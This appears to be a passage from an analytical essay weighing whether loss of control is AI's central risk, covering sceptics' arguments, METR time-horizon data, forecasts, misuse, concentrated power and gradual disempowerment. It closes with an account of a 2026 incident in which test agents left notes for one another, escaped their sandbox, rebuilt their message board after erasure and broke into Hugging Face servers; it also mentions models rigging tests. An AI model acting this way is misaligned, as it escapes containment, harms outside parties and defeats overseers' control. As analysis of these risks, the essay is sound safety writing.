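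In a later essay, *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly reject the idea of a single cliff edge, denying that any threshold of capability will bring sudden effects. It was clear whether the first atomic bomb had exploded, but people still dispute whether AGI has arrived, and daily life did not change on the day OpenAI's president said AGI had arrived.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that the labour market will probably still be recognisable in 2035, but denies that this makes AI normal. The LessWrong version of the essay says that impacts "may indeed arrive gradually" and that the technology could still be unlike any before it. The objection is sound, because a history of slow adoption is evidence about how fast AI will spread, not about who will end up in charge.

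### LeCun's and Newport's doubts

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton for work on neural networks, thinks that human-level AI is coming, but not from language models. In his view they lack a working model of the physical world, lasting memory and a real ability to plan, and researchers will need a different design to supply these. He has also argued that a system which writes one word after another accumulates errors. If each step carries a probability *e* of a mistake it can't recover from, it completes a task of *n* steps with probability

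(1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If *e* were 0.1%, a task of 10,000 steps would succeed about once in 22,000 attempts. Agents now finish programming tasks that would take a person a day or more, so they must notice and repair most of their own mistakes. The formula is correct, but *e* has turned out to be much smaller than LeCun's argument requires.

LeCun's separate argument that people would stay in control does not depend on language models failing. He argues that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, and that engineers can design AI to pursue its goals only within limits they set. They would improve those limits through experience, much as they made jet engines safe. But MIRI's system for moving a ball up a hill has no urge to dominate either, and it still has a reason to resist being switched off. LeCun's case therefore depends on engineers being able to write limits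 that hold, which nobody has yet shown for a system more capable than its designers.

The computer scientist Cal Newport (2025) complains in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, spent a long interview on the dangers of superintelligence without explaining how anyone would build it. Newport compares this to a talk at a bioethics conference about the best fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. He thinks the usual answer, that an AI slightly smarter than people will build a smarter one, avoids explaining anything. He thought the best coding models of the time struggled to produce much beyond simple demonstrations.

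A safety researcher who shares Newport's doubts about language models replied beneath the post that if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars to clone a Tyrannosaurus, and some founders of the field feared it would kill everyone, lectures on fences would be reasonable. He added that even LeCun and other critics of language models consider superintelligence plausible within 20 years. Newport's demand for a mechanism was fair, but his evidence about coding is out of date, and the companies are now testing the mechanism he dismissed.

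Different evidence would refute each of these views. Newport's objection gets weaker as AI takes over more of AI research. LeCun would be wrong about language models if a system built on one learned and planned as well as people do, though he could still be right about control. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept very fast progress in the laboratory because they expect AI's abilities to advance faster than its effects. They would be wrong if AI gained lasting power that people had not chosen to give it and could not take back.

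### Whether AI research speeds itself up

Newport's question has a precise form. Whether AI research would accelerate into Good's intelligence explosion depends on two numbers. Each doubling of AI's ability multiplies the amount of useful research that AI can do by some factor *s*. But researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so the next doubling of ability requires more research than the last, by a factor *q*. If the first doubling takes a time *T*, then doubling number *n* takes

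*T* × (*q* ÷ *s*)<sup>*n* − 1</sup>.

Progress accelerates if *s* is larger than *q* and slows if *s* is smaller. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and each doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the one before.

| Effect of each doubling of ability on useful research | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research doubles (*s* = 2) | 9 months | 6.8 months | 5.1 months |
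| Research grows by half (*s* = 1.5) | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Research grows by a fifth (*s* = 1.2) | 15 months | 18.8 months | 23.4 months |

In the top row, the formula fits infinitely many doublings into four years. That can't happen, so some physical limit would have to stop the acceleration, but it might do so far above human ability. In the bottom row, progress slows down even though AI still improves itself, so "AI that improves AI" is not enough for an explosion.

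Sceptics mostly argue that *s* is small because research also depends on other resources, such as computing power. A million AI researchers in one company would have to share its chips to run their experiments. Suppose a project spends 80% of its time on thinking and programming and 20% waiting for experiments to finish. AI that does the thinking and programming ten times faster would make the whole project only about 3.6 times faster. Even if that work took no time, the project would be only five times faster.

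Narayanan and Kapoor particularly emphasize real-world testing. A driverless car has to cover many miles on public roads before anyone knows how safe it is, and greater intelligence does not remove the need for that testing. They also describe a "production-progress paradox" in science, where researchers publish more and more without discovering correspondingly more. If AI research works the same way, counting lines of code and experiments will make *s* look larger than it is. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the first of its two reports with that title, cautioned that research has many potential bottlenecks and that overall progress would probably lag behind the company's measures of activity.

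People who expect an explosion reply that better researchers waste fewer experiments. AI could choose the most informative ones, run them on small models first, and get more work out of the same chips. Improving an AI model also requires much less testing in the outside world than improving a car. This last point weakens the comparison with other technologies, at least until the research turns to skills that can only be tested in the outside world, such as running a business or caring for patients.

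The best evidence on this dispute comes from inside one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the pace doubled, as Salvaggio reported, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR also observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That finding matters most for whether *s* exceeds *q*, but outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, along with most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations.

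In *Updates from METR report*, the researcher Tom Davidson (2026) breaks the feedback loop into steps to work out what METR's estimate implies. He concludes that better models now add far more research labour than he had thought. Progress sped up without a matching acceleration in computing power, which he takes to rule out the strictest bottleneck theories. He still thinks a shortage of computing power could slow progress later, and that the question of an explosion "could go either way".

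His caution seems right, because any large addition of labour can speed up research for a while, so one doubling of speed fits all three rows of the table. To tell the rows apart, researchers would have to see whether each gain takes more or less time than the one before. Davidson also warns against taking comfort in the slower rows. He expects fully automating AI research to make progress two to three times faster even without an explosion, and thinks society could not cope with that either.

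### What AI can do in research now

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR gives AI agents a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. That length is measured in human working time, so a model with a ten-hour horizon may finish a ten-hour task in minutes.

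In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. It also reported that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled humans who tried the same tasks.

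Models did worse at tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also fell short of humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he was not surprised. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, which are concentrated in programming and mathematics, as Salvaggio's account of training on checkable answers would predict. Choosing what to research next has no checkable answer, so it may become the bottleneck for a company that automates everything else.

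The time horizon estimates are rough. METR's task set for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. Cotra, who works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that by March its estimate for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66. She had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and the 12-hour result convinced her that this was much too cautious. November's 27-hour horizon is close to her original prediction, though METR had changed the tasks in between.

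The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. He could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could bias the trend as well as the horizons.

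Some doublings in the length of tasks AI can complete are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as those that take 30. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This explains some of the rapid early growth, but the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to regular above 30 minutes, so the finding gives little reason to expect the trend to break now.

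OpenAI measures how well AI agents do the tasks its own staff give them, which are closer to everyday research. In October, the agents completed unaided an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves OpenAI's models to users.

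These are real tasks, which is a major advantage over a benchmark. But the researchers choose what to delegate, and their choices change. The 46% figure understates the improvement if they hand over harder work as they come to trust the agents, and overstates it if they have learned which jobs the agents are good at. The company is also measuring its own products.

METR's small pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids this problem by giving everyone the same work. It randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes it hard to attribute the gap to better researchers choosing the better model, but the pilot compares only two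 models on one task, so it doesn't show how much AI speeds up research as a whole.

### From 27 hours to a working month

A working month is about 167 hours, or 6.2 times METR's 27-hour horizon. That is 2.63 doublings, since 2<sup>2.63</sup> is about 6.2. At 3.6 months each,

2.63 × 3.6 ≈ 9.5 months,

which would bring a one-month horizon in the early autumn of 2027.

The date depends on which trend one extends. In METR's January data, the doubling time was 196 days for the trend starting in 2019 but only 89 days for the trend starting in 2024. At those rates, the wait would be about 17 months or under eight. An error in the starting value matters less. If 27 hours is 2.3 times too high, the date would be only about four months later, because a trend this steep soon makes up the difference.

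Even if the trend continued exactly, a one-month horizon would mean a 50% success rate on month-long tasks that are self-contained, mostly in software, and have checkable answers, not that AI could do any month-long job. If a model fails at a constant rate per hour of work, a 50% horizon of 167 hours corresponds to a 99% horizon of only about two and a half hours. The extrapolation also doesn't show whether such a system would want to escape, or could keep itself running if it did.

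The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks such extrapolations are badly misleading even about research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looks at the 80% horizon, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, inside OpenAI and Google. Extrapolations from METR's data put the best model's 80% horizon at 26.7 hours in September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which implies an internal figure of about 12 minutes.

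At a 50% success rate the gap is much smaller. OpenAI's 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks suggests a 50% horizon of roughly three hours in real work, about a ninth of METR's figure. If the failure rate per hour were constant, the 80% horizon would be nearly an hour, not 12 minutes. Agents must therefore be failing many short tasks for reasons other than length. Perhaps the instructions were vague or the task was impossible, an objection Naam himself lists.

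If the real-world horizon also doubled every 3.6 months, a ninefold gap would delay a one-month horizon by less than a year. Naam's more important finding is that it doubles more slowly. He reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far less from June to October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the gap between performance on benchmarks and on real research will keep growing, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But five months of data from one company is limited evidence, and Naam had little data from Anthropic, which may be ahead.

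### Patel's forecast and Erdil's

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel long argued that progress would be slow because AI models cannot learn on the job as people do, which is one of the better-known arguments for that view. Earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. But in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

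He gives two main reasons. METR's work at Anthropic convinced him that AI is already speeding up AI research considerably. He also saw AI advance in fields where a computer can check the answers, above all mathematics, and concluded that it could advance in AI research the same way. A computer can check much of that research, for example by measuring whether a script runs faster. His argument is weaker for the parts of research that are more like designing METR's tests than solving an equation.

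Patel still holds his old objection. In a follow-up episode, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he agrees that the models' poor ability to learn makes them less productive, and he denies that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all office work. His forecast requires only that AI can automate AI research and that the resulting systems then acquire the abilities that today's systems lack.

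Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects full automation much later, with a median date of 2040. In essays from 2025, he argued that progress in AI software depends on experiments, which need computing power that companies cannot multiply just by adding AI researchers. He also expected AI to struggle longest with abilities that evolution refined over millions of years, such as moving through a cluttered room or staying sensible over a long and messy project. His doubts are about both *s* and the distance from AI research to everything else people do.

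In November Erdil debated Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Kokotajlo's group had just moved its forecasts to earlier dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that AI could replace all of a company's human researchers by the end of 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that METR's report implied. That is a reason to take the speed-up seriously, but also not to put much trust in the models.

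The most useful result of the debate is that Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities are not very far apart and that society needs a workable plan in either case. If even the more sceptical of a government's two advisers saw a one-in-five chance of an explosion within about two years, the government would have little excuse for waiting to find out who was right. An explosion would leave people much less time to prevent a loss of control, though it would not itself be one.

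### What slowness would change

If AI advances gradually, people can get warnings. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that 20 years ago many of his colleagues dismissed the idea of an AI takeover because they expected obvious signs to come first, such as agents that broke out of containment or AI that solved the most famous problems in mathematics. He points out that both have now happened, and complains that people respond by choosing a new sign to wait for. The sceptics were right that there would be warnings, but they also assumed that people would act on them.

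Gradual progress also lets developers correct mistakes. If a system tried to escape and failed, engineers could study the attempt, fix the weakness it used, and test the fix on the next system. MIRI's worry that developers will get only one critical try would be less serious, because they could fail several times with systems too weak to take control, and small steps make it more likely that the lessons will apply to stronger ones.

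But progress that is slow enough for engineers to handle can still be too fast for legislators. The EU needed three years for its AI Act. At METR's rate, time horizons would double ten times in that period, making them about a thousand times longer. If AI took three years to take over AI research, developers would have many chances to intervene, but legislators might pass only one law, written for systems that had since been replaced. Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in institutions therefore depends on Naam being right that progress in real work is much slower than the benchmarks suggest, or on governments learning to act faster.

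A slow loss can also be final. When a small community gives up its language, each family sensibly chooses to raise its children in the majority language. The community could still reverse course for two or three generations, but not after the last fluent speakers die, and no one can name the year in which it lost the language. Gradual disempowerment, in which institutions come to depend on AI instead of people, could follow the same course without any AI system trying to escape.

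People can regain control only while some of them can still do the work that AI has taken over. A hospital that wants to take prescribing back from an AI system needs doctors who have kept in practice, and a company that wants to stop automated research needs people who understand its models. Keeping such people costs money every year and brings no visible benefit until something goes wrong, so competition gives every organisation a reason to let them go.

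## The case that misuse, concentrated power or gradual erosion matters more

AI could cause a catastrophe without escaping anyone's control. It might do exactly what a terrorist or a dictator asks, or serve everyone so well that people slowly lose their influence. Critics who worry about these outcomes agree with Tegmark about the stakes but deny that loss of control over AGI is the central danger.

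Barak (2026), in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, imagines that the arrival of AGI has gone very badly and asks what the cause might have been. Boaz Barak is a computer scientist with ties to Harvard and OpenAI, though he writes only for himself. He describes five kinds of scenario, which can overlap:

- People use AI to cause mass harm, for example with cyberattacks or engineered diseases.
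- Misaligned AI harms or disempowers people, which is the danger Tegmark has in mind.
- A few people use AI to gain power over everyone else.
- AI shifts the balance of power between countries in favour of authoritarian ones.
- Many smaller problems combine into a disaster with no single cause, which Barak calls a "hot mess".

Barak guesses that if AGI turns out badly, it will be through a "hot mess". In his example, job losses turn the public against AI and slow data centre construction, so companies keep their scarce computing power for their most lucrative clients. After a terrorist attack that uses AI, the American government withholds new models from the public, and development continues in secret. China starts its own secret programme. Eventually one side thinks it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

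Barak considers a takeover by AI less likely because of what he calls "bounded misalignment". Today's models lie, cheat and disobey, but their failures are usually related to the task. A model told to fix a program might rig the test, but it doesn't pretend to work on the program while pursuing an unrelated plan. If that holds, developers can use one model to monitor another without much fear that the two will conspire. Barak points out that models can already carry out long plans, citing an OpenAI model that recently refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry with reasoning whose summary ran to 125 pages.

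This is decent evidence about current models, but Barak accepts that scheming could still emerge in more capable ones. He expects misalignment either to grow or to shrink as AI helps to build its successors, because staying level would be a strange coincidence. He is optimistic that developers can make it shrink, and his ranking of the dangers depends on that.

### Misuse

AI can make misuse more dangerous by giving rare skills to many people. Suppose that one person in ten million would release a deadly virus if they knew how to make one. The expected number of attackers is 0.001 if 10,000 people have the skill, and 10 if AI gives it to 100 million people.

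But an attacker who has the knowledge still has to get materials, make the weapon and spread it, all without being caught. Barak thinks knowledge matters most for biological weapons, because the materials and equipment may already be available to many people.

The best argument for putting misuse first is that misuse requires neither AGI nor misalignment. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, cites research by Collaborations Pharmaceuticals on whether drug-discovery methods could produce compounds resembling the nerve agent VX. Such software is tool AI in Tegmark's sense, so a ban on AGI would leave it legal.

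Barak is more hopeful about cyberattacks. Companies neglect security partly because other people bear much of the cost of a break-in, and small hospitals can't afford staff to watch their networks all night. AI makes both problems cheaper to solve, so he expects it to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. Attackers may adopt it sooner, which would fit the rise in AI-assisted attacks in the autumn of 2026.

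People could recover from almost any cyberattack and most pandemics, and the survivors would still be in charge. Misuse would be irreversible for humanity only if it killed everyone or ruined civilisation beyond repair, which is far harder than killing millions. There is therefore a strong case that misuse is the most imminent catastrophic risk, but a weaker case that it is the least reversible.

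Keeping dangerous models away from the public and securing them against theft lowers the risks of both misuse and loss of control. But research on making AI obey its user doesn't help when the user is the attacker. Developers can train models to refuse harmful requests, but openly available models keep improving, so Barak expects refusals only to delay misuse while better defences are developed, such as early detection of new viruses and checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

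### A few people in control

Anyone who wants to seize a country has always needed helpers, and helpers can refuse. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, a guide for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that AI could remove the need for them. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon takes 1.5 million to run. With enough AI workers, a handful of people could run an operation that large without persuading anyone that it was a good idea. Barak gives the example of AI tax agents, which would not leak, resign or alert the press if a government told them to target its opponents.

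80,000 Hours describes several routes to a coup. Officials might train military AI to obey the head of state instead of the law. A company might give its models a secret loyalty to itself, which they would pass on to the models they help build. A country with a large lead in hacking might take over another country's robotic army.

Voters could also lose influence more slowly. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, a government would have less reason to care what voters wanted. Voters might also struggle to notice the change if they relied on AI advisers that the same companies had built.

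Concentrated power could plausibly be the greatest risk because it remains possible even if researchers learn to control AI perfectly. Perfect control would make it easier, since a dictator needs an army that obeys and AI could serve as one. The motive also requires less speculation than an AI system's instrumental goals, because many people have wanted absolute power and used it terribly. The Khmer Rouge, for example, killed about a quarter of all Cambodians in four years.

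80,000 Hours ranks a takeover by power-seeking AI as its top problem and includes concentrated power among the others it considers most pressing. It also gives reasons why power might stay distributed. Today's powerful people would resist newcomers, competing developers might keep up with one another, and plotters could be deterred from a coup by the fear that a misaligned AI would turn on them too.

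Replacing an army and a civil service would require roughly human-level AI, but not superintelligence. Weaker AI can still help a government that is already becoming authoritarian. Barak notes that when lawmakers wrote laws to limit governments, they did not anticipate AI that can identify anonymous critics or watch a whole population.

One possible safeguard is to give AI systems principles that would make them refuse to help with a coup. Barak doubts that this would work, because a model inside a classified network has too little information about the outside world to distinguish assisting a coup from stopping one. He also objects in principle to an "AI Snowden" that would leak secrets whenever its values required it, because he thinks people should make those decisions. He would rather give legislators, courts and journalists powerful AI for monitoring the government.

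Guarding against concentrated power conflicts with guarding against loss of control. A tyrant could make good use of an AI system that never defies its operator, but a system that sometimes does is harder to control, even if its reasons are excellent. A narrow rule, such as refusing to act against a court order, would give up less control than letting the system act on its own moral judgment in general.

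Barak's worry about authoritarian countries creates a similar conflict. He wants the United States and its allies to keep their lead over China by building more chips, power stations and data centres. That would speed up the race Tegmark wants to stop. A pause that only democracies observed could lower the risk of losing control while raising the risk that an authoritarian country dominates the rest.

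### A world that stops needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people to function. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of GDP and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so most businesses have to employ people, sell to them, or both. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has led even autocrats to build schools. There has also been a limit to how harmful an ideology could become, because one that destroyed its followers would have nobody left to spread it.

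AI that did all this work better and more cheaply would remove those limits. A company that kept its human staff would lose business to one that didn't. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might come to resemble oil-funded states, which can ignore their citizens. AI would replace soldiers who might have refused to fire on a crowd. If AI systems wrote, recommended and increasingly consumed most of a culture's content, ideas could spread without benefiting any human.

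*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models gradual loss of control as a process in which people lose their jobs and then can't afford to live, so much of its remedy is to manage AI's spread and meet people's basic needs. The obvious way to meet those needs is to tax AI and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that such payments would make citizens depend on the state just as it stopped depending on them. The government could stop the payments at any time, even after people had lived comfortably on them for decades.

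The strongest reason to put gradual erosion first is that it can happen without any AI system disobeying anyone. Every system could do exactly what its owner asked while people as a whole lost their influence, so solving the control problem for each system would not be enough. Gradual erosion also needs no sudden jump in ability, though it does require AI that outperforms people in nearly every role. Such AI is AGI by most definitions, even if it arrives too gradually for anyone to date.

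Early on, people could reverse the process by hiring one another again, at some cost. Kulveit and colleagues think it would eventually become "effectively irreversible" because people would also lose the means of resisting it. Strikes would achieve little if nobody needed the workers' labor, and a state with good enough AI could break up protests before they began.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this leaves out how societies behave. In the story, feedback always makes things worse, and people slide towards disaster with little resistance. In reality, people form unions, parties and protest movements, so a trend can split or reverse. Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

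Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that people would notice and stop the process, and reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. The objection still has force, because the outcome depends on whether people resist while they still have leverage. But Jedlička doesn't expect resistance to be peaceful or orderly. The mere expectation of powerful AI might cause social upheaval before the AI arrives, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a healthy bank. That makes a smooth decline less likely and Barak's hot mess more likely.

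### How present harms could build up

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could end civilisation or permanently cripple it. A *decisive* catastrophe is a single abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, and is the kind Tegmark's cliff depicts. In an *accumulative* catastrophe, smaller harms weaken society over many years until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

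Her example is set in 2040. Deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and criminals can break into everything from power grids to refrigerators. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments struggle to respond together, partly because years of disinformation have made people distrust them, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

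Harms accumulate when they arrive faster than people can repair the damage. Suppose a country needs two years to recover from a serious disruption. It can recover fully between disruptions that come every three years, but not between disruptions that come every year. If the disruptions also damage the courts, newspapers and power companies that do the repairing, recovery takes longer each time.

No step in this process requires AGI, so a ban on AGI would not prevent it. Several of the harms already exist. If Kasirzadeh is right, present harms and existential risk are not entirely separate problems, since making voice fraud harder today may also help prevent a collapse in 2040.

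The weakest part of her account is the claim that the collapse would be permanent. She acknowledges that earlier civilisations fell without ending humanity, but replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, not that people can't recover from it. If the power grids failed, there would still be people who knew how to rebuild them, and no superintelligence would be trying to stop them.

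Kasirzadeh herself says that her argument doesn't make every present harm an existential concern. A wrongful arrest is an injustice whether or not it weakens civilisation. Her argument gives extra weight mainly to harms that damage a society's ability to correct its mistakes, such as the loss of reliable news. She asks for "equal attention" to the two kinds of catastrophe, so she disputes the priority given to sudden takeover without giving priority to something else.

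### Where the remedies conflict

Kasirzadeh thinks decisive and accumulated catastrophes need different institutions. Against a decisive catastrophe, she recommends central control like that over nuclear weapons, with international monitoring and strict rules for developers. Against accumulated harms, she wants many separate bodies that each watch one sector and share their findings. She believes governments can do both, but Barak sees a tension between control and distribution in almost every AI policy. The table shows the likely effects of four measures against loss of control.

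| Measure | Loss of control | Misuse | Concentrated power | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let only a few licensed developers build advanced AI | Lowers it | Lowers it | Raises it | Little effect |
| Make AI more obedient | Lowers it | Little effect | May raise it | May raise it, as people delegate more |
| Audit models for hidden goals | Lowers it | Little effect | Lowers it | Little effect |
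| Ban AGI | Lowers it | Lowers it a little | Depends on who enforces the ban | Slows it |

The clearest conflict is in the first row. A single developer with no rivals would have no commercial reason to skimp on safety, and fewer people could use its models to make weapons. 80,000 Hours accepts both points but warns that the struggle to become that developer could make everyone more reckless. Barak adds that even a pause could entrench the leading companies, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entrenched the countries that had already tested a bomb.

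Barak would keep releasing strong models to the public, with close monitoring. He suggests that a North Korean intelligence officer might try an American model if the only risk were a refusal, but not if the attempt might expose the plot. He also argues that a model reliable enough for national security work, or for training its own successor, should be reliable enough for the public with suitable safeguards. That doesn't quite follow, because a public model has to withstand a billion users, some of whom are trying to break it. But he is right that secrecy adds a danger of its own, since fewer people would notice a failure.

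Some safety measures protect against both rogue AI and would-be dictators. For example, an auditor who looks for a model's hidden goals can also find a hidden loyalty to its maker. Barak was pleasantly surprised by *AI 2040 Plan A*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, because it combines controls on development with full transparency about research and wide access to AI.

### The reply open to Tegmark's side

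Defenders of Tegmark's claim can reply that several of these rival risks are ways of losing control. Gradual disempowerment is close to what Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control. A hot mess could also make an AI takeover more likely, because frightened governments would race in secret with weaker checks. Even a coup might lead to loss of control, because plotters who replaced human soldiers with AI would be relying on it completely. Clark quotes Aguirre's version of this argument, that AI will "less and less bestow power" and "more and more absorb power" as it becomes more intelligent and autonomous.

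The reply is fair, but it makes the original claim much less specific. If loss of control includes every process that leaves people without influence, it is central almost by definition, and calling it central no longer helps anyone decide what to do. A government that feared a superintelligence would escape would fund containment research, which would not help citizens whose labour and votes had stopped mattering.

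Defenders can say that under the remaining rival risks, people would still be in charge and could change course. This reply works well for misuse and most kinds of collapse. It is harder to apply to a permanent dictatorship, in which somebody is in charge but nearly everyone else has no say.

Dictatorships have not been permanent so far. Even a regime with only a 1% chance of falling each year would have a 63% chance of falling within a century. 80,000 Hours argues that AI could remove the usual causes of collapse. Strikes and uprisings would fail because the ruler would need neither workers nor soldiers. AI could keep enforcing the ruler's wishes after the ruler's death, and a dictator who ruled the whole world would have no foreign enemies. A change of heart or a quarrel within the ruling group might still end the regime. But if the remaining chance of collapse were 0.1% a year, the regime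 would have an even chance of lasting almost 700 years.

Such a dictatorship would take away humanity's options, which is the loss that concerns Tegmark. His side could reply that the loss is not irreversible because the dictator could restore freedom at any time, but only the dictator would have that choice. For everyone else, the loss would be as final as a takeover by AI. It might well be less severe, because a human ruler has more reason than an indifferent machine to keep people alive, and might even make them rich.

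Which danger is larger also depends on how well control research goes. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people can control advanced AI, that uncontrollable AI would lead to a permanent loss of control half the time, and that controllable AI would lead to a permanent dictatorship a fifth of the time. The chance of a permanent loss of control is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%, and the chance of a permanent dictatorship is 0.8 × 0.2 = 16%. If research raises the chance that people can control AI to 90%, the risk of permanent loss of control falls to 5% and the risk of permanent dictatorship rises to 18%. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the research is still worth doing on these invented numbers, but the added risk of dictatorship cancels two-fifths of its benefit.

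Tegmark's side can use Aguirre's argument about absorbed power to reply that a dictator who relied on a superintelligence would soon become a figurehead, turning the dictatorship into a loss of control. But a cautious dictator could stop at human-level AI, which Aguirre concedes may be manageable, and ban anything stronger to avoid losing power.

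## What the incidents of 2026 show about losing and regaining control

Most of the arguments so far concern systems that nobody has built. In July 2026, however, AI agents in two separate tests attacked outsiders without being told to. People stopped the agents both times, so the loss of control didn't last. These incidents are still the best evidence available about how people lose control of AI and what they need to regain it.

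### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and retrieve a secret code as proof. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company runs such tests to learn what its models can do and which safeguards they need before release. OpenAI therefore gave the models fewer safeguards than its public products have. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

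The trouble began in training, two months before the breach. On 12 May, an agent that needed a file it couldn't reach left a note in a shared service, asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, and an OpenAI team noticed part of this around then. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

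On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the shared service and brought it down. The next day OpenAI discovered that someone had taken administrator control of the service. The company took the service offline, repaired the weaknesses it had found, and resumed testing on 7 July. The repair also erased the agents' notes, but the managers in charge didn't know about the message board. By 8 July agents had built a new board and were back on the internet.

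On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials that someone had left exposed online. The next day, agents used these and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to run their own commands on its servers. In under 13 hours they expanded their access from one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

OpenAI did not stop this attack. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents suddenly stopped running, including all the main coordinators, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. It reported the attack to the police and then disclosed it publicly on 16 July, still without knowing who was responsible.

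OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised another alarm, when agents were breaking into the company's own research systems. Its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on 20 July, and Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials from its own investigation. OpenAI publicly admitted its part on 21 July.

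Switching everything off took longer. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July and blocked ExploitGym completely on 20 July. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down every use of the research model's family, but they later found another version and shut it down on 29 July.

The agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and seen a limited amount of internal data. They also proposed a change to Hugging Face's code, but it never took effect. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) calls the immediate consequences limited but adds that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done much more damage.

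### How late the alarm came

OpenAI took nine days to connect the break-in at Hugging Face with its own models, more than 16 times as long as the agents took to spread from one server to several groups of machines. If the agents had been trying to do lasting damage, they would have had plenty of time.

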